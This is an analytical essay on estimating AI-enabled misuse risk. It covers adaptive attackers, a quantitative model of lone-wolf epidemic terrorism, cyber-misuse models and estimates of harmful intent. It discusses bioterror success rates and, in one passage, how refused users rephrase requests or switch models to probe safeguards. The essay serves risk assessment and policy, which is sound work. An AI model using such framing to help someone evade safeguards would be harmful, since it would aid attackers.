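The original prediction is correct in the first column, but relying on it leads to more deaths in the other two. It also remains correct if the attacker can adapt but his research is too weak to change his choice. For example, if he could learn only that B's chance of success was 40% or 80%, and A's was 25% or 35%, he would choose B every time.

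Brown and Cox call the last column the lowest-risk case because the attacker sometimes finds that neither plan will work and stays at home. This happens 28% of the time. He succeeds the other 72% of the time, whereas an attacker who cannot investigate succeeds only 60% of the time. By their figures, better information leads to fewer attacks but more successes, so the number of attempts can be a misleading measure of danger. An AI system could similarly reduce attempts while increasing harm if it helped people recognise in advance which plans would fail.

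Their other main example shows how averaging across attackers of different skill can mislead a defender. In an invented set of past attacks, type A succeeded 46% of the time and type B only 11%, so a defender using these averages would protect against A. But elite attackers had mostly used A, and ordinary attackers had mostly used B. Within each group, B worked about twice as well. Elite attackers succeeded 91% of the time with B and 50% with A, while ordinary attackers succeeded 10% of the time with B and 5% with A. Extra protection against A would push both groups towards the method that works better for them. Assessors who keep skill tiers separate avoid this mistake, provided they also notice when attackers in a tier could switch methods.

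### Conditional estimates, game models and ranges

Critics of Brown and Cox could accept the examples and still use attack probabilities. Ezell replied in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate these probabilities. The estimates would then be conditional, with the analyst giving one probability of an attack on B if the attacker can investigate it and another if he cannot.

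The example shows that this can work even if the defender knows only how likely the attacker is to be able to investigate B, not what he will discover. The defender assigns probability *q* to the attacker being able to investigate B, and otherwise assumes he can investigate nothing. Expected deaths are then 60,000 + 120,000*q* with heavy protection against B and 120,000 + 24,000*q* with a split budget, so splitting is better once *q* exceeds 62.5%.

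Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have. This is true of the attacker's particular discovery, but it is a less persuasive objection to estimating *q*. Brown and Cox themselves accept in their first paper that analysts can model an attacker's future information, and they urge analysts to do so. They object to analysts who skip this work and ask an expert for a single number.

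The two sides also disagreed about what a small example can prove. Ezell objected that nobody had shown the alternative methods would work on problems of realistic size. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their counterexample does disprove the claim that the formula always ranks attacks correctly. But Ezell and colleagues had called expected consequences a useful first indicator, which is a claim about how well the formula usually works. An invented example can't show whether that claim is true, and Brown and Cox are right that the formula's defenders had not shown it either.

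The critics have the stronger argument about the record of expert forecasts. Ezell cited a US defence research project, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, whose standards were 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation which found that crude models could come close to those figures largely by predicting no change. Such a model misses the start and end of every conflict. The problem is worse for mass-casualty attacks, because a forecaster who predicts none every year will nearly always be right without being useful. Brown and Cox also cite research by Philip Tetlock to argue that expert probabilities for political and military events do slightly worse than random guesses. His research covered a broad range of political forecasts, so it gives reason to be wary of estimated intent rates but doesn't show how wrong they are.

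Game-theoretic models don't require experts to predict what attackers will choose. But analysts must still specify what attackers want and know, and a wrong assumption about either can produce a precise but wrong answer. These models usually describe an opponent who has already decided to attack and will pick the best available plan, which is close to assuming a fully determined attacker. Analysts need another source to estimate how many such opponents exist.

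The remaining option is to use a range of probabilities. Brown and Cox recommend listing all the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows (an "uncertainty set") and choosing the defence whose worst result is least bad. In the table, the worst result is 612,000 deaths with protection against A, 342,000 with protection against B and 144,000 with a split budget, so the defender splits the budget. If the attacker cannot investigate anything, this choice leads to 60,000 additional expected deaths. The approach removes the need for a single probability, but someone must still decide which possibilities are plausible enough to include, and a very unlikely one can determine which defence is chosen.

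All these examples concern where to spend a fixed budget. Brown and Cox start with an attacker who exists and is looking for a plan. If there were only a 1% chance of such an attacker in a given year, every figure in the table would be a hundred times smaller, but the best defence in each column would be the same. The total number of attackers therefore doesn't affect how best to divide the budget, though it does matter when deciding whether to spend the money at all. With a 1% yearly chance of an attacker who can investigate B, the split budget saves 5,760 lives a year on average. With a chance of one in 100,000, it saves about six.

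The adaptive-attacker argument is a strong objection to confident predictions of which attack someone will choose, but a weaker one to estimates of how many people want to attack. That number can also change, since good defences may deter people from trying. But a range for the total number of attackers may still be useful even when no one knows which methods they will choose.

### What carries over to AI systems

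Attackers can probably adapt more easily to an AI system's safeguards than to a reactor's. Someone who inspects a reactor's fence risks arrest. A user whose request is refused can rephrase it, open another account or try another company's model, and learns something about the safeguards each time. Bans and monitoring make this probing riskier, but the consequences are rarely as serious as those of being caught at a reactor. Attackers who can adapt this way belong in the right-hand columns of the table. A developer who guards only the route to harm that experts think most likely should expect some people to find another.

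Some nuclear security practices would also transfer well to AI. For example, regulators write down why they excluded an adversary, and the IAEA suggests reviewing the threat every 12 to 18 months. It also tells authorities to ignore a site's existing security when judging whether an adversary is capable, because an operator might later remove protection that seemed unnecessary. Hong and colleagues did something similar when they tested AI models with the safety classifiers switched off. A stated limit on the threats an operator must handle would also help AI companies, which cannot be expected to defeat every hostile state alone.

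The design basis threat applies most directly to the theft of a model's weights, the files that contain its learned parameters. The company knows what it has to guard and which servers hold it, and can test its security against a specified group of intruders. The concept applies less directly to misuse of the model, such as for a biological attack, because the AI system is then the attacker's tool rather than the target. Someone who wants to damage or rob a reactor usually has to get past a known perimeter, but an AI developer may see only a few questions from one account among millions, while the preparation and the attack happen elsewhere. If the weights are public, the developer may not see even the questions.

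The number of attempts also matters more for AI. Suppose a reactor's defences would fail against the specified force one time in twenty, and such a force attacks once a century. The defences would fail about once in 2,000 years. If an AI safeguard fails only once in a thousand malicious requests, it fails ten times a year with 10,000 such requests annually, and about once a decade with 100. These figures are invented, and few of the failures would lead to an attack. Regulators can leave the frequency of attacks out of a reactor's design partly because a site that can beat the specified force is safe enough at any plausible rate of assault. AI developers cannot yet assume the same about a safeguard that large numbers of people can test at home.

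Nuclear security and AI restrictions also burden different people. Guards at a reactor cost the operator money but barely affect anyone who uses the electricity. Restrictions on an AI system affect its legitimate users every day, so the developer has to decide how much to restrict it, and that decision depends on the number of attackers. Brown and Cox could advise the government to make power grids and pipelines more resilient without estimating the chance of an attack, partly because a resilient grid also copes better with storms and accidents. A filter that blocks a legitimate biologist's question has no comparable benefit in years when nobody attempts an attack.

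## How an intent-weighted assessment is calculated

An assessor who weights attackers by intent has to put a number on every term in the expected-harm formula. Righetti did this for one threat, lone wolf epidemic terrorism. Righetti defines a lone wolf as one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The model leaves out state programmes, larger groups and agents that don't spread between people, such as anthrax, so Righetti suggests treating its results as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

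### The inputs

The model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people in a group
- the share who could succeed in the laboratory
- the share of those who could also manage the practical side of an attack
- the intent rate
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates the first four values separately for each skill tier (biology PhDs, science graduates and everyone else) and uses the same last two values for all three tiers.

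To estimate the number of PhDs, Righetti multiplies the roughly 2,600 relevant doctorates that American universities award each year by 16 (the number of year groups still of working age, reduced to allow for outdated skills), by 0.6 (the share who could afford the equipment), and by 3.5 (to extend the figure from the United States to the world). The result is about 87,000, which Righetti raised to 150,000 after looking at private data. Similar steps give 20 million science graduates and 200 million others.

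Laboratory success means producing a known virus in a working laboratory, without police interference. Experts disagree strongly about how hard this is. One panel of twelve put the chance at 55–75% for highly skilled individuals and 0–5% for novices, while a later survey implied about 11% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates. Righetti uses 20% for the more skilled group and 1% for the less skilled. These averages allow for people who give up. In the model, only 32% of those who put in a month's effort continue for three months, and 8% for a year.

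Operational success covers obtaining materials, avoiding detection and releasing the virus. Righetti estimates it only for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, reasoning that anyone skilled or stubborn enough to do that is probably better than average at the rest. The annual intent rates are 0.3 attempts per million PhDs, 0.03 per million graduates and 0.01 per million others. They are based on past attacks, comparable kinds of violence and expert forecasts.

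Righetti estimates the chance of an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that known viruses include one capable of causing an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%. He puts average deaths at 2.5 million per epidemic, based on natural outbreaks.

Righetti then asks what would change if a future AI system passed two tests. The first is the three-month laboratory trial described earlier, in which AI raises the share of graduates who succeed by ten percentage points. In the second, graduates use AI to write attack plans, and judges chosen by the US national security community give the plans an average of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study. The table shows the model's rounded inputs, with the value without AI before the arrow and the value with AI after it.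 The last two rows are products of the rows above.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Intent rate (attempts per million people per year) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| People who could succeed | 20,000 → 40,000 | 66,000 → 726,000 | 66,000 → 660,000 |
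| Expected successful attempts per 1,000 years | 6.0 → 12.1 | 2.0 → 43.6 | 0.7 → 13.2 |

The original's summary table labels operational success as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped", but the detailed tables show that the model uses it as the share who get through. This share stays the same with AI because Righetti assumes that two effects cancel out. AI helps people plan, but the people who can now succeed in the laboratory are less able on average than those who could succeed without it.

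The change in the graduates' laboratory success involves a substantial judgement. Righetti adds the ten percentage points from the trial directly to the average for all attempts, but the trial's participants have a laboratory, money and three months to use them. On the model's figures, about two-thirds of people who put in a month would give up before three. If AI added ten points for those who lasted three months and nothing for the rest, the graduates' average would rise from 1% to about 4%, not 11%. People who continued for longer might gain more than ten points, which would raise the average somewhat above 4%.

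The scenario is also hypothetical, since Hong and colleagues found no clear gain in completion in their shorter trial of mid-2025 models.

### The results

Righetti gives a range for each input as well as a central value. The graduates' laboratory success rate, for example, has a range of 0.1% to 4%. A computer draws a value for every input, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times. The estimate is the median result, and the interval contains the middle 90% of results.

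Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records) then made their own estimates. Righetti asked them to spend about five hours on the task and paid the experts $1,000 and the forecasters $400.

| | Without AI | With AI, before any safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People who could succeed (Righetti) | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (Righetti) | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
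| Yearly chance of an epidemic (reviewers) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year (Righetti) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Deaths per year (reviewers) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The abstract on GovAI's website gives 0.1% to 0.6% as Righetti's own result, but in the full report those are the reviewers' medians.

Multiplying the rounded inputs by hand gives higher risks than the simulated medians. The expected successful attempts in the first table add up to 8.7 per 1,000 years without AI and 68.8 with it. If each has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, the yearly risk is about 0.17% without AI and 1.4% with it, compared with 0.15% and 1.05% in the simulation. One reason is that most of the ranges have long upper tails, so the product of the central values may differ from the median of the products.

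The report is also inconsistent about operational success among graduates and others. The summary table uses 33%, the detailed tables use 26%, and the text uses 50%. The yearly risk with AI is 1.1% if the figure is 26% and 2.0% if it is 50%. These differences are small compared with the interval, which runs from 0.15% to almost 13%.

Righetti calls the death figures expected deaths, but they are medians, and the expected-harm formula requires an average. A few simulated epidemics with enormous death tolls pull the average well above the median. If the results are roughly lognormal (bell-shaped when plotted on a logarithmic scale), as the intervals suggest, the average is about four times the median, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it.

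Righetti also considers an AI system that could help people identify a more dangerous virus. This doesn't increase the number of people who could succeed, but it raises the yearly chance of an epidemic to 1.3% and deaths to 52,000 a year (4,000–985,000). Almost all the extra harm comes from deadlier epidemics, and none from more attempts.

### What weighting changes

In the simulation, AI increases the number of people who could succeed about 11-fold, but the risk of an epidemic only about 7-fold, because nearly all the newly capable people are in the graduate or "other" groups, which have lower rates of harmful intent than the PhD group. An assessor who counted only capable people would overstate the relative increase in risk by about half.

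The model also doubles the intent rates of graduates and others, assuming that more people will try something that has become easier. On the rounded inputs, the number of capable people rises 9.4-fold and successful attempts rise 7.9-fold, which brings the yearly chance of an epidemic to 1.4%. If the intent rates were held fixed, successful attempts would rise only 4.7-fold and the chance would reach about 0.8%. This doubling of intent, which no capability test measures, therefore accounts for nearly half of the final risk.

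Weighting also changes which group appears most dangerous. Without AI, PhDs are about 13% of the people who could succeed but make about 70% of the attempts expected to succeed. With AI, the number of successful attempts expected from PhDs doubles, but their share falls to about 18%. On these figures, a policy focused on vetting specialists would make sense without AI but would miss most of the danger with it.

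This result depends on the assumption that PhDs have ten times the graduates' intent rate, which Righetti's reviewers disagreed about. One assumed that people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalise, perhaps because they tend to be more successful financially. Three others made similar points, while two argued the opposite. If PhDs are only as likely to try as graduates were before AI, the yearly chance of an epidemic falls from 0.17% to about 0.07% without AI, and from 1.4% to about 1.2% with it. AI then appears to multiply the risk by 18 instead of 8, but the risk it adds only falls from 1.2 percentage points to 1.1.

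The added risk is the more useful figure for a developer considering safeguards, and about 90% of it comes from graduates and others. So the number of graduates who would attempt an attack matters more to the decision than whether PhDs are unusually dangerous. Righetti's sensitivity tests show why the graduates' intent rate matters. Deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only their laboratory success rate is raised to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their intent rate is raised to one per million. If both are raised, deaths exceed 100,000.

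Much of the uncertainty affects the estimates with and without AI equally, so the model can still be used to estimate how much AI multiplies the risk, even though the two intervals overlap heavily. If every intent rate in the model is ten times too high, both probabilities are also ten times too high, and AI still multiplies the risk by seven. But AI would then add 0.09 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, rather than 0.9. The model is therefore more informative about the relative increase than about the level of risk, but the benefit of a safeguard depends on the level.

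### Cyberattacks, where attempts are common

Many cyberattackers want money, and they attack often enough that assessors can start from records of real cases. The nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimate how many actors carry out a given type of attack and how many attempts each makes in a year. The baseline figures cover attackers who use little or no AI, and they draw on threat intelligence and past incidents. A specialist reviewed each model. The models have no separate intent rate, because an active criminal group has already shown that it wants to attack.

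To estimate the effect of AI, the modellers linked these figures to two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which test how well AI systems perform cyber tasks. Experts estimated the number of actors, how often they would attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do if they had an AI system with a given score. A simulation like Righetti's then combined these estimates into expected economic damage per year.

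Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine scenarios in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed far more about AI's effect on the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the chance of success. Their estimates also varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder. Some of the disagreement arises because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attacks has no upper limit. But the experts agreed least about the quantities that a test of success per attempt doesn't measure, even in a field where attacks happen every day.

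The modellers also used language models to simulate experts, since consulting people about every scenario would be slow. The simulated probability estimates were close to the human ones, but the estimates of AI's effect on the number of attacks and the damage were often much smaller. The simulated estimates also had narrower uncertainty ranges, which is not evidence of better knowledge. A cyber assessment that relied on them could understate AI's effect on the number of attacks while appearing more certain about it.

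A later proposal combines the number of actors and the attempts per actor into a single term. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to convert different AI companies' thresholds into a common measure of expected harm. They calculate the expected harm from each route of attack with and without AI, and attribute the difference to AI. In their main calculations, AI increases the number of attempts on every route and the chance of success on some, but doesn't change the harm per success.

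An invented example shows how much the number of attempts can matter. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million, so victims lose $100 million in total. AI then adds 500 attempts and raises the success rate to 12%, which brings the total to $180 million. An assessor who measured only success per attempt would expect $120 million and miss three-quarters of the increase. The 500 should include only attempts that would not have happened without AI. If a gang uses AI for an attack it was already planning, the number of attempts stays the same.

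Anterola and colleagues also adjust the result for how a developer releases the model. They give access through a public interface a weight of 1 and restricted access less than 1, and they allow more than 1 for openly published model weights. This indirectly accounts for the number of potential misusers, though the values, like the other inputs, are illustrative assumptions.

Modellers of cybercrime can check their inputs against an estimate of total damage. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model's figures for the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per success without AI multiplied to $5 trillion a year, at least one of them would be wrong. Righetti has no comparable check, because no lone attacker has caused an epidemic.

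Even the cybercrime total is rough. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, and the larger estimate also includes spending on defence. That estimate also can't show how many attacks AI will add.

Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biology and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a threshold. Different aims partly explain why Righetti published a number anyway. Anterola and colleagues want a minimum standard that outsiders could audit and eventually enforce, and an interval spanning a factor of 70 or more is little use for that. Righetti wants to show roughly how large the risk might be and which assumptions drive it.

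### Whether multiplying guesses adds false precision

One of Righetti's reviewers complained that the process "seems like it would compound any errors in estimation". If five inputs are each twice as high as they should be, their product is 32 times too high. The final figure can also look more exact than the guesses behind it, as 1.05% does. An alternative is to ask experts to estimate the total directly.

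Righetti's reviewers first gave a range for each input. They then saw the result the model calculated from those ranges and made an overall estimate, which could differ from it. Several chose a different figure, but the group medians stayed close to the model's. This is weak evidence for the model, because the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and had just seen the result of their own inputs.

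A larger survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, is a better test because its respondents had not seen Righetti's estimates. On the closest comparable questions, their median estimates were about 0.3% a year without AI and 2% with it. Righetti suspects that the survey's baseline is higher partly because it also covers laboratory accidents. The direct estimates are about twice as high as the model's, a small difference on a subject where individual experts differ by factors of hundreds. But the people answering both kinds of question could share the same misconceptions, and even if experts had agreed about the result of Hong and colleagues' trial, they would have been wrong.

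Errors don't always compound, since one input may be too high and another too low. For graduates, setting every input except deaths to its highest value gives a yearly risk more than 400,000 times higher than setting them all to their lowest. Righetti's interval for the total risk without AI spans a factor of only 70, because extreme values rarely coincide when the computer draws the inputs independently.

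Righetti included no formal correlation between inputs, to keep the model simple. But an expert who overestimates how easily graduates could succeed may also overestimate how many would be tempted to try. In that case, the true range would be wider than the published one.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Righetti warned reviewers that splitting an estimate into many steps tends to make the result too low. People forget that anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, or hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%. Asking separately for the total gives reviewers a chance to correct this, which is a good reason to collect both estimates.

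*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* argues that publishing numerical estimates lets experts find exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates together, which verbal descriptions of risk don't allow. The paper also warns against basing decisions on the numbers. Together, the argument and the warning are a reasonable answer to the objection that the estimates are falsely precise, provided that anyone who quotes the results repeats the warning.

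Estimating each step separately also makes the assessment easier to revise. Suppose a new trial showed that AI would bring graduates' laboratory success rate to 5% instead of 11%. Using the rounded inputs, the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI would fall from 1.4% to about 0.9%, and anyone could check the change. An expert who had said "about 1%" would have to guess again, and nobody could tell what success rate the first guess had assumed or how many graduates the expert thought would try.

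## Estimating how many people would attempt mass harm

Righetti estimates that science graduates make 0.03 attempts to start an epidemic per million people per year, or one attempt a year for every 33 million graduates. Homicides in the United States are roughly 2,000 times as common, at 50 to 80 per million people per year. Nobody counts people who set out to start an epidemic, as police do homicides, so Righetti had to infer the rate from other evidence.

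The estimate depends on what counts as an attempt. Some people would tell a pollster that a pandemic would be a good thing, fewer would press a button to start one, and fewer still would spend weeks trying to cause one. Righetti chose the one-month minimum because the laboratory work takes at least that long.

### Four ways to estimate the rate

The most direct method counts people who have sought such weapons. Righetti used the Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Database, a University of Maryland record of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By Righetti's count, it lists 581 attempts. Between 1993 and 2024, 48 involved individuals seeking biological agents, and in 13 of those the agent was something other than a toxin. Nobody knows the education of about half of these people, but at least half of the others had a degree. Righetti therefore counted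 half of the 13 cases and divided by 21 million science graduates over 30 years, which gives 0.01 attempts per million graduates per year.

This figure counts everyone who sought a biological agent as someone who would have tried to start an epidemic. Many would not have, so it may be too high. But it may also be too low, because the database includes only three early-stage plots, which suggests that it misses most people who gave up or were stopped early. Righetti assumes the two errors roughly cancel out.

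A stricter count gives a lower rate. Rose Hadshar, who built a separate database that Righetti draws on, judged which organisations would have pursued epidemic agents if the biology had been feasible. She found one strong candidate, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones. She put the total at about 2.5 cases between 1970 and 2024, or 0.002 per million graduates per year. Several candidates, including al-Qaeda and Islamic State, were far larger than the groups of up to five that the model covers. In the main text, Righetti settles on about two cases in 30 years and again reports a rate of 0.01, but two cases among 20 million people over 30 years is 0.003 per million per year.

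Another method starts from other kinds of rare violence. Wikipedia lists 32 plots to assassinate an American president since the Second World War. Righetti guesses that epidemic terrorism is about as common per person as these plots, and gives the rate as about 0.1 per million. That rate appears to be a mistake, because it comes from dividing the 32 plots by 400 million person-years, but an average of 175 million American adults over almost 80 years comes to nearly 14 billion. Righetti's appendix gives one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million, about a fortieth of the figure in the main text.

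The same appendix gives rates for other violence, converted here to the same unit.

| Kind of violence | Yearly rate per million people |
|---|---|
| Murder-suicide by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 0.3 (per million pilots) |
| Serial killers, United States | 0.3 in the 1980s, 0.05 in the early 2010s |
| All mass shootings, United States, 1976–2018 | 0.08 |
| Public mass shootings, United States, 1976–2018 | 0.015 |
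| Plots to assassinate the US president | 0.0025 |

Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably at least ten times rarer than mass shootings, serial killing or pilot murder-suicide. Yet the final intent rate for science graduates, 0.03, is twice the American rate of public mass shootings. The two could be consistent only if a great many people work on an attack for a month and then give up, since the intent rate includes them and the shooting rate includes only completed attacks.

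The belief-based method works forward from extreme views to violence. Righetti considers three kinds of belief that could justify starting an epidemic: apocalyptic religion, hatred of humanity and radical environmentalism. Righetti estimated how many Americans hold these beliefs by comparing the size of related online forums and the number of internet searches with the same figures for mainstream movements, whose size is known from polls. The median estimate is 330,000 people, of whom about 27,000 would endorse a violent version of their belief.

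Few of those people would act. Each year, about one in 6,300 Americans who say they support jihadist violence joins a foreign jihadist group, and about one in 650,000 who support far-right political murder commits one. Righetti uses a similar range for people with epidemic-related beliefs, with a midpoint of one in 60,000, or roughly one violent act every two years. Righetti then assumes that between 10% and 50% of these acts would be attempts to start an epidemic. This gives one attempt in the United States every ten years, or 0.0005 per million people per year, with a published range of 0.00002 to 0.01.

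Righetti considers this a lower bound because it covers only three ideologies and leaves out people who want violence first and find a reason later. One example is Thomas Crooks, who shot at Donald Trump in 2024 without a clear political motive. But the true rate could also be lower than this method suggests. Online forums attract people who are joking, and the final assumption is high, since hardly any violent extremists have ever worked with an infectious agent.

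For the last method, Righetti drew on the larger survey mentioned earlier, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, in which 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risks from language models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people would be in 2028. Righetti reports that another question was what proportion of people in each skill tier would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon, intending to kill more than 10,000 people.

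The central answers were about 10 per million for biology PhDs and 0.1 per million for people without that expertise. Righetti gives the range for PhDs as 1 to 100 per million and treats it as an upper bound, suspecting that some respondents misread the question. Two respondents' answers implied a rate of one in a thousand, which would mean 150 PhDs starting work on an epidemic weapon every year.

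The respondents' other answers also suggest that these rates are too high. At 10 per million, 150,000 PhDs would make 1.5 attempts a year. If 11% succeeded in the laboratory, as the same survey implies, and the rest of Righetti's model were right, PhDs alone would cause an epidemic in about 2% of years. But the median expert put the yearly risk from all human causes, including accidents, at 0.3%. Multiplying medians from separate questions can mislead, and the 0.3% refers to larger epidemics, but a sevenfold gap suggests that people can judge the overall risk more easily than the number of people who would try to cause an epidemic.

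In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, respondents' forecasts of overall biological risk moved notably closer together once they saw each other's answers and the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. That trial measured skill, so it gave them no reason to agree about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

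The table compares the four methods. All rates are attempts per million people per year.

| Method | Published rate | Central figure after checking the arithmetic | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past chemical and biological cases | 0.01 (science graduates) | 0.002 to 0.01 | Could be either |
| Other rare violence | 0.1 | 0.0025 | Could be either |
| Extreme beliefs × willingness to act | Above 0.00002 to 0.01 | 0.0005 | Probably too low |
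| Survey | Below 1 to 100 (PhDs); below 0.01 to 100 (graduates) | 10 (PhDs); 0.1 (non-experts) | Too high |

### How the final rates fit the evidence

Righetti's final rates have wide 90% ranges. They are 0.3 per million for biology PhDs (range 0.03 to 3), 0.03 per million for science graduates (0.003 to 0.3) and 0.01 per million for everyone else (0.003 to 0.3). Righetti gave the past cases and comparisons more weight than the survey, but didn't publish a formula for combining them.

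The graduates' rate of 0.03 per million is hard to derive from the corrected figures. It is halfway, on a logarithmic scale, between 0.01 and 0.1, the two reference-class figures in the main text. If Righetti calculated it that way, using the corrected figure for presidential plots would reduce it to about 0.005. In the appendix, Righetti averages the estimates based on past incidents and on beliefs to get 0.001 per million, one-thirtieth of the final rate, but does not reconcile the two. For 20 million graduates, a rate of 0.001 means one attempt every 50 years (the appendix gives 25), while 0.03 means one about every 20 months.

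The final rates imply about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide across the three tiers, or roughly 80 over 30 years. Over about the same period, the database contains 13 cases of individuals seeking a biological agent other than a toxin, and few if any of them were trying to start an epidemic. The final rates can therefore be right only if most attempts never become public.

The five forecasters who reviewed Righetti's rates gave a median range of 0.01 to 1 per million for graduates, about three times as high as Righetti's. They had already read Righetti's draft, which may have influenced their estimates.

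### What the public record leaves out

Most attempts may well go unreported. The FBI noted in 2022 that American state and local authorities don't have to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves. Databases often leave out plots that police stop early or that the plotters abandon. Righetti gives the example of the poison ricin, which has been involved in about eight publicly known incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some of the experts Righetti consulted felt strongly that more than ten people a year intended to use it, over 30 times the rate of publicly known incidents.

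The ricin multiplier of 30 shows that the public count could be far too low, but it can't be used to correct the count for a different weapon. Applying it to the 13 database cases would give nearly 400, more than enough to account for the 80 attempts that the final rates imply. However, ricin does not spread from person to person, and someone who wants to poison people with it may not want to start an epidemic. The multiplier is also only an impression, although some of the people who hold it may have seen evidence that the public has not.

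Terrorism also comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and people inspired by the movement but with no connection to a group carried out half of them. A 30-year average would have misestimated the rate in both periods. Media coverage might also encourage imitation, as some studies suggest it does with suicides and public shootings. Yet Covid-19, the most heavily reported outbreak in living memory, does not seem to have made Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons. One of Righetti's reviewers expected the pandemic to put people off such weapons, while another thought that cuts to American science funding might be radicalising scientists. A wave like the jihadist one would triple the rate, which would greatly increase the danger, but the uncertainty about unreported attempts is larger still.

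Finally, no terrorist has caused an epidemic. Between 1970 and 2019, most biological attacks used anthrax, salmonella or ricin, and together they killed nine people. If an event's true rate were 3/*N* per person-year, there would be a 95% chance of seeing at least one case in *N* person-years, so seeing none makes higher rates unlikely. Suppose no science graduate is known to have tried to start an epidemic in the past 30 years, which is 600 million person-years. The rate is then probably below 0.005 per million person-years, provided every attempt would have come to light. If only one attempt in 30 would, the limit rises to 0.15. Righetti's 0.03 falls between these limits, so whether it is plausible depends on how many attempts stay hidden.

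But the record does rule out the highest answers in the survey. At 100 attempts per million, 20 million graduates would make 2,000 attempts a year. With Righetti's other inputs, those attempts would cause more than one epidemic a year, which people would have noticed.

### Whether anyone wants this kind of harm

Because there are so few cases to count, much of the estimate depends on assumptions about motive. The case for a very low rate is that most terrorists want attention for a cause, and bombs or assassinations get it with much less work. An epidemic would also kill their own supporters. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread between people. Terrorists also tend to avoid untried methods. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the attacks of 11 September 2001 because of "its scale and complexity", and studies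 of lone attackers find that they usually choose simpler plots than groups do.

Those who expect a higher rate point to the exceptions. Aum Shinrikyo tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax to bring about an apocalypse. Some of Righetti's interviewees thought the cult, or Ted Kaczynski, who sent mail bombs in the hope of bringing down industrial society, might have pursued viruses if they had had access to modern biology. A person acting alone also has fewer allies to protect. Torres (2018), cited by Righetti, found online communities that openly discussed using pathogens and accepted the deaths that would follow. An attacker who wants attention might prefer an epidemic because no attacker has caused one before.

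The two sides are partly describing different people. The restraint of al-Qaeda and Islamic State is good evidence about organisations with followers and political aims, but much weaker evidence about a misanthrope with neither. Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed agreed that wanting to start an epidemic is exceptionally rare, but several still thought that someone might try once in a generation. If 999 in 1,000 violent extremists would refuse to use a contagious weapon, the estimate depends on the remaining one in 1,000.

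It is harder to estimate how many people who already want to kill strangers would choose a biological weapon. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the average American mass shooter as a man in his mid-thirties with no particular expertise or resources, and asks whether he would use a biological weapon instead of bullets if he could. There are about 0.08 mass shootings per million Americans each year. If one in ten of the attackers would spend a month working on an epidemic instead, the intent rate from this group would be 0.008 per million. If one in a thousand would, the rate would be 0.00008. Both shares seem defensible, and no one has data to help choose between them.

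The motive can be unclear even in a clear case of biological terrorism. The FBI suspected Bruce Ivins, then an anthrax researcher, of sending the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Righetti cites him as a reason to think that specialists are more likely to attempt an attack. But his suspected motive was to win political support for his vaccine research, and he had little reason to expect that an epidemic would do this better than a few letters. The case shows that a specialist may misuse his training, but it is poor evidence that specialists want to cause mass death.

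### Whether the estimates can rank skill tiers

Errors that affect every tier equally would not change how the tiers rank. If the authorities miss 29 of every 30 attempts, whoever makes them, all the estimated rates are too low, but PhDs could still be ten times as likely to try as graduates. Assessors could then use the estimates to decide which tiers to worry about most, even without knowing the absolute rates.

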